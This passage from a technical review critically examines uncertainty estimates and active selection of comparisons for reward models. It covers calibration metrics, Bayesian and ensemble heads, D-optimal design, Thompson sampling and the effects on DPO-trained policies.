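Consider a hypothetical model tested on 100 comparisons. On 60 of them it predicts a lead of 3 and gets 57 right. On the other 40 it predicts a lead of 0.4 and gets 24 right. These numbers match the Bradley-Terry probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated. Now give every response an interval of the same width:

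| Half-width of every interval | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unconfident and right | Unconfident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 3 | 24 | 16 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 19 | 0 |

The score rises to 0.59 at a sensible interval width, even though the uncertainty is the same for every response and so gives no information about where labels are missing. The model is confident when its predicted lead is large, and large leads are usually right. A learner that used these intervals to find the pair with the widest range of plausible preferences would pick the pair with the smallest predicted lead, which is uncertainty sampling.

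The score also depends on $\beta$, which doesn't affect how queries rank by $u$. *RewardUQ* sets $\beta$ to 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The search over settings described in the paper doesn't include $\beta$, so some of the differences between methods may come from the choice of $\beta$.

The calibration error for the bounds has a similar weakness, because bounds that are too wide add nothing to it. The researchers sort predictions into bins by their upper bound, then add up how far the observed frequency exceeds the average upper bound in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. For example, if a bin with a fifth of the predictions has an average upper bound of 0.70 and people preferred the response 75% of the time, the bin adds $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$ to the error.

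Bounds with zero width can also pass. The researchers count every comparison in both orders, so for each bin where the model predicts too low, there is another where it predicts too high by the same amount. With zero-width bounds, the bound error is therefore exactly half the expected calibration error. A model with a calibration error of 0.02 and no uncertainty estimate would have a bound error of 0.01.

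### The starting model mattered most

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model had a larger effect than the method. With general Qwen 3 models, the two methods that keep the language model frozen did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change its features. The frozen methods did much better with the Skywork models.

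A general language model's features may represent the topic of a response clearly but its helpfulness only weakly. Tuning on preferences makes differences in helpfulness larger in those features. This also changes the Bayesian head's uncertainty, which depends on the features alone.

But a better ranking score doesn't necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates. Suppose a model is confident on 70% of the comparisons it gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and those two shares stay the same, its score rises from 0.39 to 0.50. The researchers attribute the Skywork models' scores to both higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly, though not perfectly, with their benchmark accuracy.

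The Skywork models had also been trained on about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. Anyone who wants to learn a familiar kind of preference can use them, but a suitable backbone may not exist for an unusual task or a specialist group of annotators, the cases where active selection would be most useful.

Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models. Their evidence is that the rate of confident errors fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. That could happen without overconfidence, because a rate of 5% can fall by at most five percentage points. Their calibration plots cover models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter models are slightly overconfident when their predictions are far from 0.5, though most of their predictions stay near it.

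Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, in language models that predict text, ensemble spread shrinks with parameter count $N$ roughly as $N^{-0.08}$ to $N^{-0.20}$. From 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, it would fall by 27% to 55%. The errors that all members share shrink faster, so disagreement reflects a growing fraction of the total error. It is unclear whether this holds for reward heads on one frozen model, but the result suggests that disagreement need not miss a larger share of the error as models grow.

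### Dropping the weights from the Hessian

The Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* uses the shortcut described earlier, adding $dd^\top$ to the Hessian for each labelled pair instead of $s\,dd^\top$. Here $d$ is the difference in features and $s = p(1-p)$ is the variance of the predicted answer.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain that the two factors make a pair informative if its features differ a lot and its outcome is in doubt. They compare the second condition to chess, where we learn little about either player from a game between a world champion and a beginner. Without $s$, only the first condition remains. The resulting matrix would be correct for ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise, where every measurement is equally noisy.

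In the two-feature example, the shortcut does little harm. It lowers the standard deviation of the reward difference on query A from 0.10 to 0.04 and leaves query B at 1, so the learner still asks B. The order can change when people have labelled both features, but one of them only in lopsided comparisons. Suppose the reward has two features, with a standard normal prior on each weight and these past labels:

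| Feature | Weight | Past comparisons | Spread with $s$ | Spread without $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 pairs that differ by 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 pairs that differ by 4 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The spread is the approximate standard deviation of the predicted preference for a new pair that differs by 1 in that feature. With $s$, feature 2 is twice as uncertain as feature 1, because the predicted winner had a 98% chance in each of its ten comparisons. Without $s$, the spreads are 0.025 for feature 1 and 0.015 for feature 2 before rounding, so the learner would query the wrong feature.

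Leaving out $s$ also makes the Hessian depend only on which pairs people compared, not on their answers. A learner that ranked queries by the uncertainty of the reward difference could therefore choose all its questions before anyone answered the first.

The printed formulas contain another mismatch. The researchers fit the reward by minimising the average loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, but they add $\lambda I$ to a Hessian that sums over all $n$ labels, when matching the fit would require $n\lambda I$. With 62,000 labels, the prior used for the uncertainty is therefore about 250 times as wide as the prior used for the fit, unless their code rescales $\lambda$. This exaggerates uncertainty in directions that no label covers, which might even help when choosing queries.

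### Calibration after a calibration filter

Expected calibration error on RewardBench was mostly below 0.10 for all four methods, and the bound error was mostly below 0.04. However, the bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

The methods look similar partly because of how the researchers chose the settings. For each method, they tried a range of learning rates and penalties, discarded any combination with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, and kept the remaining one with the best ranking score. A method well calibrated at only a few settings would look as good in the final comparison as one well calibrated at nearly all of them. The difference would matter to someone with a few hundred labels and no spare data for such a search.

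Other researchers have achieved low calibration errors with methods irrelevant to query selection. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of 2.76% after rescaling the gap between two scores with a curve fitted on half of the benchmark and tested on the other half. Such rescaling doesn't change the order of the gaps or add information about missing labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 5.2% for its best model on RewardBench, compared with 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline. It calculates the error over three quality tiers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for pairs.

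### Uncertainty on unfamiliar text

Active learning selects comparisons unlike those already labelled, which makes calibration harder than on familiar text. RewardBench differs somewhat from the training sets, but fine-tuned language models that answer questions have been tested more severely. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA, an existing method that estimates uncertainty with adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its calibration error was 6.5% on questions like those in training and between 5.6% and 7.1% on two similar sets. On chemistry and physics questions, the error rose to 26% and 30%, while accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%.

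The ranking of methods can also change as questions become less familiar. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a Laplace approximation added after training had the best calibration on familiar questions and under small shifts, but mostly lost its lead under large ones. The paper attributes this to the method's fixed rescaling, which becomes outdated when the questions change. Comparing methods only on familiar questions could therefore favour the wrong one for active learning.

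Evidence is mixed on whether the uncertainty of reward models rises where it should. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that its uncertainty responds to new domains and to corrupted training data. The response to new domains is useful for choosing queries, but the response to corrupted data may not be, because more noisy labels won't help much. *RewardUQ* classes the uncertainty from this type of model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each reward, as aleatoric.

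*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared language models trained with penalties of different strengths for departing from their original behaviour. With stronger penalties, the models' responses were closer to the reward models' training data, as measured by the reward model's internal features, but the reward ensemble was more uncertain. These correlations are across whole models, so they don't show what happened for individual responses. They are still a reason not to assume that an ensemble disagrees most about the least familiar text.

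Formal coverage guarantees can also fail in active learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds intervals that contain the observed reward at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This guarantee requires the test and calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A learner that picks the most uncertain pair in the pool breaks this condition because it selects that pair for being unusual.

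### Testing the estimates by using them

All these measures evaluate one prediction at a time, but the value of a query depends on how its answer would change other predictions. Suppose two queries have the same spread, but answering one would also settle 500 similar pairs, while answering the other would settle only that query. The first is a much better question, and no calibration measure can distinguish them. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, 2020) makes this argument for regression models and recommends judging them by how well they choose data for a known set of test points.

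*Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (2022) also proposes judging approximate posteriors by their performance in active learning. It suggests duplicating the dataset, or letting the learner pick the same item repeatedly, so that a method has to recognise repeated queries to do well. Clarke's CartPole test with copied pairs was a small version of this.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on all four methods in *RewardUQ*. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, from the same group, ran it on one of them, an ensemble of heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. The researchers used the ensemble to choose pairs, then trained a separate reward model on the resulting labels. Choosing the pairs with the widest preference bounds raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.297, against 0.278 for random pairs. The difference, 0.019, is just under the 0.02 that the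 researchers treat as significant. Because the final reward model is trained separately, the same set-up could compare the other three methods without favouring any that fit the data better.

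## What active selection gains on language preference data

Gleave and Irving used an ensemble of language models to choose which comparisons to label, but it only matched random selection. Several groups have since reported gains on language data. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, needed a third fewer labels on the same Reddit summaries. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported that its best method needed far fewer queries than the usual practice of choosing pairs at random. Shen and colleagues, Cercola and colleagues, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* also report gains, although several of the selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* did worse than random selection.

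| Study | Source of uncertainty | What the learner chooses | Labels | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Ensemble of small networks on frozen features | 320 comparisons at a time from about 92,000 | 24,000 | People |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Small network with a random input, on frozen features | 2 of 100 responses to each prompt | 32 per round | Reward model |
| Shen and colleagues | Curvature of the last layer of a small network | Comparisons from 20,000 candidates per round | 125 to 1,000 per round | Reward model |
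| Cercola and colleagues | Laplace approximation for the last layer | 2 of several responses to each prompt | 1,400 or 3,500 | Reward model |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | 20 reward heads on a frozen reward model | 2 of 30 responses to each prompt | About 60,000 | Language model |

Only Melo and colleagues used labels from people. Labels from a reward model cost less, but they may be easier for another language model to learn.

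### Why freezing the language model can help

With frozen features, researchers run each text through the language model once, store the output and train only small networks on it. This let Melo and colleagues retrain their ensemble from scratch after every batch, 75 times in all, in about a day on one GPU. Unlike in Gleave and Irving's test, each new choice fully reflected the earlier labels, and the ensemble could score the entire pool instead of 16 random candidates.

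The small networks share the same features, but each starts from its own random weights, so they aren't near-copies of one another at first.

Melo and colleagues found that selecting Reddit comparisons by information gain alone did no better than random selection, as Gleave and Irving had found earlier. Using features from language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion improved the reward model, but information gain still did no better than random selection. It did beat random selection on news summaries, which were less like the training data.

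### Near-duplicate prompts

The Reddit pool has about 92,000 comparisons but only 14,000 or so posts, so the average post appears in six or seven comparisons of different summaries. Comparisons that share a post tend to rank near the top together when ranked by information gain. In a typical batch chosen this way, about 30% of the comparisons repeated a post already in the batch. The first batch contained one post at least ten times.

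Melo and colleagues added a term that favours posts unlike those already selected. If $U$ is the information gain of a comparison and $x$ the features of its post, the score is

$$U + 0.01\,\bigl[\log D(x) - \psi(n(x)+1)\bigr]$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour, $n(x)$ counts the selected comparisons whose posts lie within that distance, and $\psi$ is the digamma function. The first part favours posts in sparse regions of the feature space. The second lowers the score as the learner selects neighbours. Because $\psi(n+1)$ grows by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, the first selected neighbour lowers the score by 0.01, the second by 0.005, and the first ten by 0.029 in total.

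Information gain can reach 0.69 in the same units, so these penalties mainly affect choices between comparisons with similar gains. The learner updates $n(x)$ after each choice within a batch, which takes almost no computation, but $U$ stays fixed until the ensemble has trained on the new labels.

With this term, nearly every batch contained 320 different posts. Over five seeds, the learner needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on Reddit summaries, and about 68% fewer on news summaries. It also outperformed three rules that sample comparisons at random, with probabilities based on their information gain, to add variety.

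The saving in labels sounds larger than the equivalent improvement in predictions. On Reddit, the log-likelihood rises only from about −0.63 to −0.61 between 2,000 and 24,000 labels. If it rises by the same amount with each doubling of labels, using a third fewer labels is equivalent to improving the log-likelihood by about 0.003 with the same number of labels. The saving can still be worthwhile when labels are expensive.

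Part of this gain came from the uncertainty estimate. Results got worse when Melo and colleagues removed information gain and selected only for variety, and much worse when they replaced information gain with the entropy of the average prediction, which favours noisy comparisons. So the ensemble could help identify useful comparisons, but only when the method also selected for variety to avoid choosing the same posts repeatedly.

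Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's tie, which may instead reflect a problem with their ensemble. For each label, they took the best of 16 random candidates, so one post was much less likely to fill a batch than if they had taken the top 320 from the whole pool.

The experiment also used labels beyond the 24,000 the learner acquired. Melo and colleagues used 33,083 labelled validation comparisons to decide when to stop training and to tune the variety term. Someone trying to save 8,000 labels wouldn't have that many to spare, and the saving could be smaller with settings chosen in advance.

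### Variety from the last layer

Shen and colleagues get variety from the same formula that measures uncertainty. They choose a batch $C$ to maximise the determinant

$$\left|\sum_{i\in C} s_i\,d_i d_i^\top\right|$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two responses in the features of the last layer, and $s_i = \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$. The sum is the Fisher information, which also appears in the Laplace approximation. Maximising its determinant is called D-optimal design. A second, past-aware version adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant, which makes it a Gaussian approximation to the information gain of the whole batch.

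The two-feature example shows how the versions differ. Query A tests $x_1$, which earlier labels cover well, and query B tests $x_2$, which they don't cover at all. In the past-aware version, the earlier labels and the prior contribute 100 in the $x_1$ direction and 1 in the $x_2$ direction.

| Batch | D-optimal | Past-aware |
|---|---|---|
| A twice | 0 | 100 |
| A and B | 0.04 | 125 |
| B twice | 0 | 150 |

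D-optimal design requires the batch to cover both directions, so it selects one question about each. The past-aware version selects B twice, because almost everything left to learn is about $x_2$.

Searching all possible batches would take too long, so Shen and colleagues approximate. They start with every candidate included and compute how strongly the determinant depends on each one. If $M$ is the Fisher information of all the candidates together, this ranks each comparison by

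$$s_i\,d_i^\top M^{-1} d_i$$

Comparisons rank higher when their differences are rare in the pool. With 99 copies of A and one of B, each A scores about 0.01 and B scores 1. But two near-identical comparisons get nearly the same score, so a batch of the top-ranked comparisons can include both. Using the full determinant would avoid this. Shen and colleagues also describe sampling comparisons in proportion to their scores, which reduces the problem.

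Shen and colleagues tested eight methods on two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, and let each method choose from 20,000 of the possible pairs. Over five seeds, both D-optimal versions ranked unseen responses more accurately than the other methods and varied less between runs. Both were also better at picking the best of 500 responses. Shen and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't estimate how many labels the methods saved.

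Two of the methods that performed worse help explain the gain. One maximises the same determinant without $s_i$, and its result suggests that selecting for variety works better when the rule also avoids lopsided comparisons. The other, *BatchBALD*, also accounts for overlap within a batch but needs posterior samples from the network. Shen and colleagues suggest that treating the earlier layers as known makes selection more stable than representing uncertainty about all of them.

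The plain version's success is harder to attribute to epistemic uncertainty. It uses earlier labels to train the features and predict $\hat p_i$, but it doesn't track which directions those labels covered. It still beat the methods outside the D-optimal family. Tracking was probably less important because each round used fresh prompts, which left little chance of repeating earlier selections. A fixed pool like the one Melo and colleagues used would be a harder test.

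Shen and colleagues also found that smaller batches helped the D-optimal methods, as in Clarke's CartPole experiments. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved every method, especially entropy, so the results depended on which comparisons were available as well as on the rule for choosing among them.

### Choosing responses that might be best

A learner that only needs to find good responses doesn't have to predict every comparison well. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this idea on prompts that each had 100 responses from a small Gemini model. After training, the reward model picked the best of 100 new responses, and a larger reward model compared that choice with an ordinary response.

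They represented uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which takes a random number as an extra input. Each value of this number gives a different reward function, much as choosing a member does in an ensemble. They compared four ways of choosing a pair:

- Passive selection takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours responses with high predicted rewards.
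- Infomax takes the pair with the largest disagreement.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions from the approximate posterior and takes the favourite response of each.

Double Thompson sampling needed the fewest queries. Infomax used the same kind of uncertainty estimate and did worse, so the choice of selection rule made a large difference. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax uses queries on responses that earlier labels have shown to be poor.

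The comparison with Boltzmann exploration comes closest to isolating the effect of the uncertainty estimate, because both methods favor good responses but only double Thompson sampling uses posterior samples. The large advantage of double Thompson sampling suggests that the estimate helped. However, the two methods also used different reward models, and averaging over many reward functions can improve predictions even when the queries are no better chosen. Running Boltzmann exploration on the epistemic network's average reward would separate these effects.

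The follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), reports a much larger gain. Its method trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 simulated labels and matched the policy that a standard offline method produced with 200,000. But the offline method collected all its responses from the original model, while the new method updated the policy after every 64 labels. The new method also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped the policy from collapsing.

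The tenfold saving therefore combines several changes. Asghari and colleagues also trained an online version with the same kind of updates and the same constant, but in which the labeller compared two random responses out of sixteen. The gap between this version and the full method measures the benefit of uncertainty-guided selection much better than the gap between the offline baseline and the full method. Their projected 1,000-fold saving with a million labels is an extrapolation from these curves rather than a measured result.

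Cercola and colleagues combined the two goals. Their learner picks the response that scores highest under a posterior sample, then picks a rival using a mix of two scores, with the balance set by a parameter $\alpha$. One score favours rivals with high predicted rewards, and the other favours rivals for which the predicted preference has a large variance. The table shows how accurately the reward model predicted a larger model's labels on unseen prompts. The baseline compares two random responses.

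| Choice of rival | Accuracy, 1,400 labels | Accuracy, 3,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance ($\alpha = 0$) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| High predicted reward ($\alpha = 1$) | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Random pair | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every setting beat the baseline, but the best one in the larger experiment didn't use variance to choose the rival. Cercola and colleagues explain that exploration becomes less useful as the reward model grows more certain. Better responses may explain the gain just as well, since a learner can find them without measuring uncertainty.

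The evidence is also limited. The smaller experiment had three runs per setting and the larger one had only one run. The baseline became less accurate with 2.5 times as many labels, which suggests that noise or unstable training affected the comparison. Cercola and colleagues also trained the last two layers of the language model, about 6 million weights, but measured uncertainty only for the final layer. They didn't test the resulting policies.

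### Quality gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compared more rules and trained both a reward model and a policy on the pairs each rule selected. Thirty language models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt. Each rule chose two of the thirty answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The learner couldn't skip a prompt, so selection affected only which answers were compared.

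The table shows the average improvement over the starting model across four sets of prompts, one of which combines two of the others. The reward-model score comes from RewardBench 2. The policy score averages tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. The policies were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

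| Rule | Pair it favours | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.283 | 0.043 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of plausible preferences | 0.287 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that might be best | 0.233 | 0.016 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its closest rival | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| DRTS | One that might be best, one that might be worst | 0.306 | 0.106 |
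| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.319 | 0.109 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst by the judge's scores | 0.328 | 0.121 |
| DeltaQwen | One large and one small Qwen model | 0.117 | 0.139 |

Choosing purely by uncertainty made almost no difference to the reward model. InfoMax beat random selection by 0.02 to 0.03 on three sets of prompts and lost by 0.054 on the fourth, Tulu 3. Even the small wins are doubtful, because the researchers tried 12 settings of the uncertainty model for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on the final benchmarks. Random selection has no such settings. If all 12 were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.011, the best would beat the average by about 0.018 by chance.

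The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did better by looking for pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. An uncertainty estimate doesn't seem essential to this gain, since MaxMin does at least as well without one. MaxMin requires the judge to score all 30 answers, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB need a judgement on only two, but they find those two using a heavily trained Skywork reward model. Comparing them with a rule that picks the answers with the highest and lowest average reward from the same ensemble would show whether the uncertainty estimate adds anything.

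Choosing pairs with large gaps is odd from the standpoint of information gain, because an ensemble that confidently predicts the winner learns little from the answer. The explanation may be that the ensemble chose the pairs but a different model learned from them. The final reward model started from a general language model, so it could still learn a lot from comparisons that the Skywork ensemble predicted confidently. Information gain measures what the selecting model would learn, so it can be a poor guide when another model is trained on the data.

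The reward-model gains from these rules may also depend on tuning. On the UltraFeedback prompts, DeltaUCB's main score was 0.339, but five runs with different seeds averaged 0.282 (standard deviation 0.011). DRTS fell from 0.312 to an average of 0.277. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as DeltaUCB's. Random selection scored 0.278 in its single run. The researchers tuned each rule separately for reward models and for policies, and they don't state which settings the repeated runs used. If the repeated runs used the policy settings, the advantage over random selection depends heavily on tuning for reward models.

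### Policies trained on the selected pairs

The gain for policies was larger and persisted in the repeated runs, where DRTS averaged 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these methods produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs.

A comparison between two mediocre answers can be useful for a reward model but bad for a policy, because DPO trains the policy to favour the better of the two. InfoMax often chose answers from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. Its preferred answers averaged 3.67 on the judge's scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.52 for random selection. Double Thompson sampling's preferred answers averaged 4.86 and its rejected ones 4.58, which left little difference to learn from. For DeltaUCB, the averages were 4.71 and 2.11.

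Preference data that trains a good policy can train a poor reward model. DeltaQwen always labels the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, without querying the judge. Its data produced the best average policy with DPO but the worst reward model.

Differences between the two studies could explain why double Thompson sampling failed in *ActiveUltraFeedback* after being the best method for Dwaracherla and colleagues. The reward model in the earlier study had to pick the best of many responses from a single language model, and comparing strong responses is good practice for that task. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested its reward models on a general benchmark and trained its policies with DPO. Its ensemble could also recognise strong answers from the beginning, so there was less need to search for them. Its version of Thompson sampling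 draws a separate value for each answer from that answer's confidence interval, which ignores that an error about one answer often comes with a similar error about another.

The policy gains also depended on the training algorithm. On the UltraFeedback prompts, DRTS scored 0.127 and random selection 0.046 when the policy was trained with DPO. With SimPO, the scores were 0.181 and 0.166, a gap no larger than the standard deviation between seeds (0.015). With IPO, DRTS led random selection by 0.035, but DeltaUCB roughly tied with it, and the policy trained on InfoMax's selections lost nearly all its ability to solve the mathematics problems.

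The policy gain from DRTS also depended on the range of answers in the pool. It fell from 0.112 to 0.017 when the answers came only from the 15 largest models, but was 0.090 when they came from the five largest and five smallest. A rule that selects for large gaps in quality needs some weak answers, and a developer who generates all responses with one good model may not have them.

### Distinctions that frozen features miss

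Selection takes little compute when the features are frozen, but as in the two-feature example, the learner never selects pairs to test a distinction that the features omit. If a language model produces the same features for a summary with the right date and one with the wrong date, even the D-optimal score for the pair is zero.

Melo and colleagues' variety term wouldn't help, because it compares posts and ignores differences between their summaries. It can also waste questions on nonsensical prompts, which Melo and colleagues warn may score highly if the language model spreads them widely across the feature space. Shen and colleagues likewise say that their method depends on informative features, and suggest that features good for generating text may not be the best for judging it.

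How much it matters that the selecting ensemble misses some distinctions depends on which model learns from the labels. If the final reward model uses the same frozen features, it couldn't have learned those distinctions from randomly chosen comparisons either. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* fine-tunes its final models, which could learn distinctions the ensemble misses if the labeled comparisons included them. A developer could check for this by collecting some random comparisons and testing whether a fully fine-tuned model predicts held-out ones much better than a head on the frozen features does.
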